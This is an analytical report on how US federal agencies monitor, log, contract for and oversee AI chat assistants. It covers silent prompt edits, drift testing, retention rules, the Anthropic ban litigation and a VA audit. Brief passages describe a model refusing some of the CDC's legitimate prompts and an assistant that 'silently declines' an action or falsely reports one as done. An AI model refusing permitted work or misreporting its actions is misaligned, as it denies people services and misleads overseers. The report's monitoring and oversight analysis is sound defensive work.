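The staff time needed for testing depends on how often the assistant changes. OPM updates FWD Chat twice a month, so an agency using the short test would judge 1,200 answers a year, which takes one person about 20 hours at a minute each. Running 300 questions every time would take 120 hours for a single rule. If an edit creates a fault that affects 2% of answers, the short test's 50 independent questions will miss it about 36% of the time. That is tolerable for a change of tone, but an edit to the line on appeals should get the full test, so a person should read each log entry and be able to ask for more testing.

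The contract should also define which test results make a change material. For example, the parties could agree that a change is material if the share of correct answers on the agency's test falls by more than five percentage points, if the share of wrongful refusals rises by the same amount, or if the assistant breaks any rule the agency has marked as critical. The exact figures matter less than agreeing on them before a dispute. The vendor could then run the test before releasing an edit, and would have trouble claiming that it hadn't identified a change the test had detected.

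Agencies need to apply the same rules to themselves. GSA's clause requires contractors to report changes, but agencies also write instructions for many assistants. America.gov, for example, is GSA's own chatbot, so requiring a contractor to notify GSA would have done little to help the public when the chatbot began refusing political questions. An agency that edits its own prompt should log the edit, rerun the tests, and have someone other than the edit's author decide whether the earlier approval still applies.

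## Monitoring assistants in use

GSA's clause requires a vendor to report a harmful edit only after the vendor has identified the harm, so an agency that wants to know sooner has to do its own monitoring. Many agencies already do some, because federal systems keep plenty of logs, but most of these logs record who used an assistant and how much. An agency can't tell from those records whether the assistant gave a veteran the right deadline.

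### Four kinds of monitoring

Officials use "monitoring" to mean at least four activities. Suppose a benefits assistant starts leaving out the exception for late appeals after a vendor's edit.

- Security logging records who signed in, from where, and what they did, so that staff can spot intruders and misuse. Everyone signed in properly, so this log would look normal.
- Usage counts add up users, requests and tokens. They would look normal too, or show slightly lower costs because the answers got shorter.
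- Quality checks compare a sample of real answers with the benefits manual. They would catch the omission if the sample included enough questions about late appeals.
- Change detection compares the assistant's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. It could show that the answers on appeals had changed, though someone would still have to read them to see that they had got worse.

Standard software monitoring tools mostly track errors and slow responses. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores the instruction. The tools report no error, and this continues for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern.

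NIST's study of the wider problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides the field into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report mainly lists unsolved problems, including a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report does not provide a procedure that agencies could copy.

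### What OMB requires

An agency's own security authorisation includes security logging. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, but doesn't require them to count how often employees use each tool. The memo requires quality checks and change detection only for high-impact AI.

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to government services. For these uses, agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Their monitoring must be designed to detect "changes to an AI system after deployment", which would include a silent prompt edit. OMB doesn't specify a method, a frequency or a number of questions. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop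 using the AI for that purpose.

An ordinary office assistant can fall outside these duties in several ways:

- Its output may not be a principal basis for anything. A claims examiner who uses ChatGPT to shorten a letter isn't basing a decision on it. If she asks whether the claimant qualifies and copies the answer, the use may well be high-impact, even though a human signed the decision. Both uses run on the same licence, and the agency may not know which one she made of it.
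- OMB's definition of an "AI system" leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor". An agency could argue that this covers a writing assistant in its office software, even if GSA's contract clause applies to it.
- Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.
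- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and must recertify the waiver every year.

A public benefits assistant that only explains deadlines is harder to classify, but it is safer to monitor it as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for an agency's decision about someone's benefits. This assistant makes no such decision, so an agency could document that it falls outside the category. But a veteran who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer may still lose the benefit. OMB's general definition also covers significant effects on access to services and doesn't specify whose decision it has to be.

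For everything else, OMB merely encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, where practicable.

### Who can see what happens on USAi

Each agency that joins USAi gets its own copy of the tool, including the part that gathers telemetry. FedScoop reported that GSA can't see other agencies' data. According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, an agency's administrators can see its logs "for a limited period of time", after which the system deletes them automatically. The logs include prompts, responses, uploaded documents, web searches, ratings and the models that users requested.

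The policy also states that the models' developers can't see any prompts or responses. But GSA's June 2026 privacy assessment, which covers only GSA's own use of USAi, lists "AI service providers" as receiving them for processing. That may refer to the cloud companies that run the models. If the policy is accurate, a developer can't use conversations on USAi to detect that its model has begun to fail there.

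This isolation protects sensitive data, but it also makes faults that affect several agencies harder to see. If twelve agencies each get one complaint after the same model update, each could reasonably dismiss it as a fluke, and nobody would see all twelve. GSA could ask agencies for monthly totals, such as the number of complaints and failed tests for each model, without asking them to share any conversations.

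### An investigation after six weeks

Suppose a GSA employee asks USAi's chat tool on September 1 whether a purchase needs competitive bids, and relies on a wrong answer. A company that lost the business complains on October 13. Under the retention rules in GSA's assessment, an investigator could expect roughly this:

| Evidence | What she could find on October 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Who signed in, and when | Probably available under GSA's schedules for IT records |
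| The exact question and answer | Gone from the raw logs after 30 days, unless someone saved a copy |
| A redacted version | Perhaps available, as GSA gives no fixed period for keeping it |
| The model requested | Perhaps available in usage logs |
| The system prompt in force | Not among the data that GSA lists as logged |
| Whether anyone checked the answer | Only if the purchase file shows it |

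GSA doesn't independently verify the assistant's answers unless "the business process using the output" does so. If the contracting office has a second person check the answer against the regulations, there may be a record of the check. Otherwise the investigator has only the employee's memory, and perhaps a chat history if it is kept longer than the raw logs.

The redacted data would be of limited help to the investigator, who might find a very similar exchange but be unable to prove that it was this employee's. Redaction could also remove a fact needed to judge whether an answer was right, such as the date of a benefits decision in a question about an appeal.

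She may also be unable to recover the system prompt. GSA's assessment mentions configuration management with change control, so old versions of the chat tool's prompt may exist. But she would have to work out which one was active on September 1. An agency that had built its own application on the API would have the text if it saved whole requests.

Even the model's name is weaker evidence than it looks. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can change how it delivers the named model, or redirect requests to another one, without involving the customer. A log of models requested wouldn't show either change.

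The investigator could ask USAi the question again, but she would be testing the assistant as it is in October, so a correct answer would be weak evidence of how it behaved in September.

### Federal records and personal data

The National Archives, which sets federal record-keeping rules, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* in August 2026. Under the guidance, whether AI material is a federal record depends on what happens to it, such as whether an agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or puts it into an official system. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. The GSA employee's exchange probably became a record when she relied on the answer for a purchase, but it probably would not have been one if she had asked out of curiosity and never used the answer.

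Employees have to decide for themselves which chats are federal records. Under USAi's rules of behaviour, they must export those records to the proper agency system. Someone who doesn't realise that a chat has become a record will probably leave it in USAi, and the raw copy will disappear.

The guidance treats audit trails, the logs of what employees asked and received, similarly. A log that stays in the AI system isn't necessarily a record, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. That makes sense for storage, but the logs may already be gone if an investigation begins after 30 days.

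The National Archives says that AI-related code written by or for an agency is likely to be a record, as are saved prompts that employees circulate or use for official purposes. It doesn't discuss system prompts specifically, but an agency's own system prompt would probably qualify on either ground. Unmodified commercial software such as ChatGPT is not a record, so the vendor's layer of the prompt probably isn't one either. An agency that wants to keep that layer should therefore rely on its contract.

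Keeping all conversations for years would solve the investigator's problem but create a worse one, because employees paste names, email addresses and case details into these tools, and a large store of that information would be a serious target for thieves. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this conflict but didn't resolve it. Removing names wouldn't eliminate the risk, since timestamps and details of a person's activity can still identify them.

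However, much of the useful evidence contains no personal data. An agency could keep every version of the system prompt, the filter settings and its test results for the life of the contract, and delete conversations after 30 days. It could label each conversation with a hash of the system prompt, so that any saved copy can be matched to the version in use at the time. If someone complains about a conversation, the agency should immediately protect it from deletion. The National Archives already has a retention schedule for records about evaluating AI tools, so keeping test results needs no new rule.

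### Asking the same questions again

Fixed test questions also avoid the privacy problem, because they don't use anyone's real case. The agency writes a set of questions with known answers, runs them on the live assistant every month and after every known change, and compares the number of failures in each round.

The difficulty is the number of questions. Let *p*₁ be the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each round needs about

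*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent trials. For a rise from 2% to 5%, this gives 585, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 590. The agency would expect about 12 failures in the old round and 30 in the new one. With only 50 questions it would expect one failure and then two or three, which could easily be chance. But 50 questions would usually be enough to catch a jump from 2% to 20%, so a short test is still worth running often.

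Using the same questions in both rounds can lower the number somewhat, because differences in difficulty cancel out. An agency that runs the test every month on an assistant that never changes has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the comparisons are independent. It should therefore rerun the test after a surprising result before accusing the vendor.

Reading 590 answers at a minute each takes almost ten hours. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a way to reduce the reading. Software sorts each response by type, such as answering, declining or referring the person to a human. The drift statistic is the share of requests for which the type differs between two versions:

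*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of response that version *t* gives to request *x*. Suppose that, out of 600 questions, 24 that used to go to a caseworker now get an answer, and 6 have moved the other way. Then *D* is 30/600, or 5%, and an official can start by reviewing those 30. Some of the changes may be improvements, and others may be random variation between runs. *D* does not detect when a wrong deadline replaces a right one, because both responses count as answers. *RADE* therefore pairs it with scoring for correctness, and adds a fresh set of questions to the fixed one.

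A fixed set of test questions goes out of date when benefit rules change, so someone has to correct the expected answers. USAi's rules forbid users to "intentionally bypass, defeat, or test" its content filters or safety mechanisms. An employee who repeatedly asks forbidden questions to see whether the assistant still refuses them could be breaking that rule, and should get written permission first.

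How often to monitor an assistant is unsettled. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For a benefits assistant, a short test every day and a full one every month would be a reasonable start.

### Detecting silent changes through an API

Researchers have found much cheaper ways to detect that something has changed, though not to identify what. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token back, then averaged each token's log probability over many requests and compared the averages from two periods. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffled the samples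 between the periods many times and counted how often the shuffled difference was at least as large as the real one.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives. The researchers then monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found one suspected change across 14 xAI endpoints and none across 19 OpenAI endpoints.

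These changes are only suspected, because the researchers mostly had no way to confirm them. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details when asked, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method also works only where the API returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the setting with the least randomness, most prompts produce the same token every time, but a border input can produce either of the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the prompt then produces the same token every time. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78%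 of the 131 endpoints they searched.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One was corroborated by a public changelog, which showed that on January 29 the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year. An agency with an API connection could afford that for every model it uses.

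These methods have several limitations for agencies. In the laboratory, both groups altered the models' weights, so the evidence that the methods catch prompt edits is indirect, although an edited prompt would normally shift the probabilities too. New hardware, or a template that inserts the date, could set off an alarm without making any answer worse. A check on a developer's API also can't detect an edit to a separate chat product, so monitoring xAI's API would not necessarily have revealed the changes to Grok's prompt on X.

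The cheap methods work best as a trigger for further checks. If the detector signals a change, the agency can run its 590 questions the next day to find out whether the change matters. It can also use the date of the alarm to ask the vendor a specific question about what happened. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether public disclosures let outsiders tell when a deployed model has changed, and warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one in use.

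### Reports from users

User reports take little effort to collect and are sometimes the first sign of a problem, especially when an assistant does something bizarre. Agencies already need a reporting channel under the Unbiased AI Principles. On USAi, employees can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and add a comment, and under the rules of behaviour they are to report "highly unusual" system behaviour as a security incident.

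User reports are a poor way to notice a small rise in plausible errors. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions about appeals a month, its error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and one in a hundred people who get a wrong answer reports it. Reports would rise from two a month to five. But even if the error rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would produce five or more reports in about one month in twenty. The reporting rate is a guess, but a person who trusts a wrong deadline has no reason to report it until it is too late to appeal.

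Faults can go undetected even in a heavily used assistant. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

Ratings can also be biased by who responds. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people will ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users will respond. Satisfaction can rise for bad reasons too, since many people like an assistant that never refuses a request. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends an alert when high satisfaction coincides with more bypassed safety filters or more leaks of personal data.

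Complaints are more useful to an agency if it immediately saves the conversation, the model's name and the prompt version. It can then write several test questions based on the complaint to find out whether the fault is common.

### Assistants that can act

Once an assistant can make changes, an agency needs a log of its actions as well as its conversations. For example, if a veteran asks a benefits assistant to update his address and it replies, "I've updated your address," the transcript records the reply but doesn't show whether the assistant changed the right file, or any file. Only a log from the case system can show that, so the software that carries out the action should write the log, and the agency should not rely on the model's own account.

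For each action, the agency would need to record:

- the time, and an identifier that links the action to the conversation
- the person for whom the assistant acted, and the account and permission it used
- the tool, the exact command and the result, including errors
- what the file contained before and after
- any documents the assistant read first, with the version of the collection it searched
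- who approved the action, if the rules required approval
- the model, the prompt version and the filters in force

The account matters because many applications connect to other systems through one shared account. The case system's log would then list every change under "benefits assistant", and an investigator couldn't tell which employee or veteran had requested each one.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* adds that developers should log the approval of every change to the system prompt and track when the vendor's model version changes.

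The log should also cover actions the assistant didn't take. OMB's list of AI risks includes a system that "silently declines to take an action". If the assistant accepts an appeal form but never files it, there is no changed record to notice. The agency can catch this by comparing the daily numbers of requests and completed actions and looking into any gap.

Collecting all this is hard because the agency may hold the conversation, the vendor the record of model choices, and a third company the document index. Rao and colleagues identify such fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring, particularly for assistants that take actions. Retention periods can also differ, and 30 days would be too short for a log that explains a change to someone's benefits. Relying on that log in official business would probably also make it a federal record.

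An agency can test its logs before it gives an assistant permission to change anything. It could have the assistant carry out 20 actions on dummy files, including a few deliberate mistakes, and wait six weeks. Then it could ask someone who wasn't involved to work out from the logs alone what changed, who asked for it and which instructions were in force.

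## Who sets the limits and who answers for failures

Logs can show which instructions an assistant was following when it failed, but not whose job it was to prevent the failure. An official who says her agency "controls" its assistant could mean that the agency has the authority to configure it, by changing its instructions, filters and tools; the ability to inspect it, by seeing those settings and the records of what it did; or the responsibility to put things right when it fails. Agencies usually have the responsibility, but often have only part of the authority and even less ability to inspect.

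### Who holds what

| | Can configure | Can inspect | Has to answer for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Weights, its own instructions and filters, its usage policy | Its own layers, and conversations where the contract allows | Its own contracts, and GSA's clause if it handles government data |
| Vendor or integrator | Its own prompt, filters and tools | Its own layer, rarely the developer's | The product, to the agency |
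| Agency | The instructions and permissions it adds, and whether to use the assistant at all | Whatever its contract entitles it to see | What the assistant tells the public, and decisions that rely on it |
| GSA | USAi's chat tool, standard contract terms, its own chatbots | Its test results, but not other agencies' conversations | USAi and its own chatbots |
| White House | Government-wide policy and orders to agencies | What agencies report to it | Its policies, to Congress and voters |

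In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using Anthropic's general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The CDC was responsible for the public-health work but couldn't remove the refusals itself. Anthropic could help, but only once it knew of the problem. It then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nothing in the court's record suggests that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

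Responsibility for OPM's FWD Chat will soon become more complicated. OPM plans to integrate it with GSA's America.gov, as Alder reported. If the combined service gives someone a wrong salary figure, two agencies and three developers (OpenAI, Google and xAI) could each have contributed to the answer. The agencies should decide before the launch which of them will take the complaint.

### The order to stop using Claude

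The most serious dispute over vendor limits began in the military and reached civilian agencies within hours. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately.

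Neither restriction had much to do with the Federal Housing Finance Agency's work, but its director announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), GSA suspended the Claude models on USAi and cancelled the OneGov deal. OPM blocked access, and a State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and Veterans Affairs followed the next week.

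The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to identify which systems depended on Claude and look for alternatives. An agency should have a list of such systems before it needs to switch anything off. FedScoop reported that some agencies replaced Claude with another provider's tools. Those agencies would have needed to rerun their tests.

On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred agencies from carrying out the order while the case continued. GSA (2026) then withdrew its announcement and restored Claude, about five weeks after removing it.

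Judge Rita Lin gave her full ruling on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, OPM and the Treasury, had issued orders that the law didn't authorise. The agencies argued that choosing among optional models was merely "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this because one agency after another had said it was carrying out the president's directive. She did not rule against five other agencies, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, on the claim of unauthorised orders because she found too little evidence that they had made a final decision.

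The president wasn't a party to the case, so Lin's permanent injunction restrains the agencies that carried out his order. It still allows them to end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

On September 25, a second court, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result about the military, ruling 2–1 that the Defense Department could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). That decision rests on a different statute and covers Defense Department work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

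Civilian agencies can buy Claude again at a discount. In September, GSA's website showed the old $1 offer extended to October 31, Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. The current 40% discount followed on October 27. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. The company gives no starting figure, so the growth may be from a small base, but the ban clearly didn't drive civilian customers away permanently.

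### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow

GSA tried to settle by contract who sets an assistant's limits. Its March draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the wording to the Anthropic dispute. The draft would also have banned an assistant from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor wouldn't have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. The ban would therefore have covered refusals caused by a prompt or a filter but not necessarily those caused by training, and an agency can't tell from a refusal alone which kind it is.

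According to Crowell & Moring, GSA narrowed the licence in June to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and to the product's commercially available features. An agency that wants a vendor to lift a restriction now has good reason to write the restricted use into its order.

The main argument for government control is accountability. Congress, courts and voters can challenge an agency's decisions, but none of them chose the vendor's usage policy. An agency also can't plan its work around a tool that may refuse a lawful task halfway through. The appeals court majority went further and accepted that the Defense Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work.

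Lin had found no evidence for that fear. Once Claude is running on the Defense Department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. This reasoning doesn't apply to many civilian products. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene, and a vendor that hosts its own assistant can edit the system prompt in minutes. A benefits agency may therefore be more exposed to a vendor's changes than the military was. This gives agencies reason to demand logs and notice of changes, though it is poor evidence that any vendor plans sabotage.

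Vendors also have a good argument that a model may be too unreliable for some lawful uses. Anthropic described its limits to the Defense Department as based on how its models behave and fail. A civilian equivalent might be a ban on letting an assistant reject disability claims by itself. Anthropic also argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so lawful uses may include some that legislators never considered.

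The public can't examine or appeal vendor limits, and a company can change them for commercial reasons. But an agency that dislikes a limit can buy another product. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made this point in court. For ordinary civilian work, buying another product seems the best answer, as long as the agency knows the limits before it signs. The contract should list them, require notice before the vendor adds any, and name someone who can quickly lift a mistaken refusal like those at the CDC.

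### Oversight inside and outside the agency

An agency oversees its AI through a chief AI officer, a governance board and an annual inventory of AI uses. GAO reported in July 2025 that the inventories of 11 agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. An inventory works well for a tool with one use, but a general chat assistant has no fixed set of uses, so a single entry for "office assistant" could cover both party invitations and medical notes.

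Outside bodies can look behind the inventory:

- Inspectors general are independent watchdogs within agencies. They can interview officials, read internal messages and subpoena documents from contractors, but they can only recommend changes.
- GAO can compare agencies, and it can test products itself, as its investigators did when they got past the safeguards of four AI platforms.
- Congress can pass laws, withhold money and demand records. In late October 2026, two senior House Democrats pressed for records of the president's own use of chatbots, according to Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*. Members of the minority party can ask, but normally can't issue a subpoena.
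- Courts can order an agency to stop, though only after somebody with a legal claim sues.

Lawsuits can also reveal facts that no routine report contains. The public knows how each agency cut off Claude largely because the government had to hand over its internal messages. But Anthropic had the money to sue, and still waited a month for the first order and six months for the ruling. A person with a small benefits claim would probably not get as far as a ruling.

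### The audit at Veterans Affairs

The most detailed federal audit of everyday chat assistants is the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It covers VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may enter patient information into both.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, with a break for the government shutdown, inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and minutes. They also examined an app in which employees shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 (59%) were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. These prompts show that staff were using general office tools for medical work. The proportion of all use that was clinical is unknown, because employees chose which prompts to share and VA had no way to measure clinical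 use.

VA hadn't classified either tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared them to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. Yet VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, and so required testing, monitoring and human oversight for it. The inspectors rightly judged the chat tools by how staff used them, and rejected the search-engine comparison because a chat tool writes new text, such as a draft entry for a patient's record.

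One VA leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is partly supported by OMB's M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy but also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. VA's approach left a doctor responsible for an AI tool's draft even though she probably couldn't see the tool's instructions or tell when they had changed.

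The inspectors also searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that the tools had caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write. A safety manager might record a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note.

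The VA Office of Inspector General had already warned of a potential risk to patients in a preliminary January memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk quoted the memo's finding that VA's health service lacked "a formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve" such risks. In response, VA added a patient-safety representative to a committee that assesses AI and planned an AI category for its reporting system.

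The final report, published on June 11, recommended defining permissible clinical uses, considering the safeguards used for Ambient AI Scribe, and adding AI to patient-safety monitoring. The health service agreed to the last two recommendations and accepted the first "in principle", with a target of April 2027 for all three. That is fifteen months after the first warning, a long time for products that vendors update constantly. Neither tool could search the web during the review, but before the report came out, VA told the inspectors that Copilot Chat now could.

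The inspectors didn't measure how often VA's tools made mistakes, which is a significant gap in the audit. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which found invented content in 1.5% of sentences and classified 44% of those errors as major. At that rate, 40-sentence notes would average about one major error for every four notes. VA's rate could be much higher or lower, depending on the model and the prompt.

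### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Agencies often answer such figures by saying that a person checks the output. But Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that having a human in the loop is "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Rojas gave no staffing figures and spoke as one official, so his remark doesn't prove that every agency is in the same position.

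The arithmetic supports him for busy public services. If an assistant answers 10,000 questions about appeals a month and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each answer against the manual, checking takes 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. People would also have to wait for answers they expected in seconds. For internal tools, checking can take as much time as the tool saves. A State Department official at the same conference estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. Employees who spent those two hours checking its work would save no time, which gives them a strong incentive to skim.

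Even with enough staff, reviewers miss some errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, since every sentence on the screen may be true. They were also more common in the study that VA's inspectors cited, which found that the AI left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information.

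Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong answers. At an error rate of 2%, they miss 40 wrong answers in every 10,000 answers. If a prompt edit raises the error rate to 5%, they miss 100, and they may not notice the change unless someone counts their corrections.

Rojas would let AI agents run without a person involved only with minimal privileges, a strong risk framework and continuous network monitoring. Those security measures are sensible, but they wouldn't catch a wrong deadline. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with Rojas and wanted to keep humans in the loop. He compared the situation to handing a child a gun, where "you are still responsible for the consequences". He is right that the agency remains responsible, but it can't meet that responsibility by assigning a reviewer who has no time to review.

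Human review can work when the reviewer has the source material, enough time and a clear duty to check. VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. Colleagues had reviewed the prompts, and the team checked the output against the originals and took full responsibility for the report. A benefits agency could reserve this level of review for decisions about individual claims. For its public chatbot, it could have staff check a random sample of answers and every answer that tells someone they have lost a right, and test the rest automatically.

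### One wrong answer about an appeal

Suppose a benefits agency offers the public an assistant that an integrator built on another company's model. While shortening the assistant's prompt, the integrator deletes a line about the exception for late appeals. Two days later, a woman who missed the deadline because she was in the hospital asks whether she can still appeal. The assistant tells her the deadline has passed, and she gives up. Six weeks later, a caseworker tells her about the exception, and she complains.

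The integrator can stop the bad advice fastest, by restoring the old prompt. The agency can take the assistant off its website without anyone's permission, and if the contract includes GSA's clause, the government can also suspend use. But a caseworker who hears the complaint on a Friday evening may not have the authority to do either, so the agency should name an official who does, and a deputy. The developer could cut off the integrator's access to the model, but that would also stop every other service the integrator runs on it. The White House could order agencies to drop the product, though the Claude episode shows how disruptive that is.

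Restoring the prompt corrects future answers but doesn't help people who already received a wrong one. Only the agency can reopen their cases. It would have to search six weeks of conversations for questions about late appeals, and some of the logs may be gone. If the assistant didn't ask for names, the agency can't write to the people affected. It could instead post a correction where the assistant appeared, tell caseworkers to ask late applicants whether they had used the assistant, and accept their answers without requiring a transcript.

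Compensation is the hardest part. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a man lost disability payments after a federal employee gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that bad advice couldn't oblige the government to pay money the law didn't allow. The woman is in a better position because the exception lets the agency accept her appeal and, if she wins, pay what she was owed. If the agency were Veterans Affairs, its secretary could also grant relief for an administrative error. She would probably get nothing for the stress or for debts she ran up in the meantime, since the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims of misrepresentation.

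The integrator's contract is with the agency, so any money recovered under it goes to the agency first. She could try to sue the integrator herself, but she would have to show that it owed her a duty, and the outcome is hard to predict. The agency must offer a consistent remedy or appeal if it has classified the assistant as high-impact. If it has treated the assistant as a search engine instead, she may depend on a sympathetic caseworker.

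To explain what happened, someone has to combine the integrator's record of the edit with the agency's transcript, and rule out a change by the model's developer. The agency should do this first, because it can demand the integrator's records if the contract gives it that right. If it won't investigate, its inspector general can. The agency should then send the woman a letter explaining which answer was wrong, why the assistant gave it and what will happen to her appeal. The integrator shouldn't be the one to write to her, since she never chose it and has probably never heard of it.
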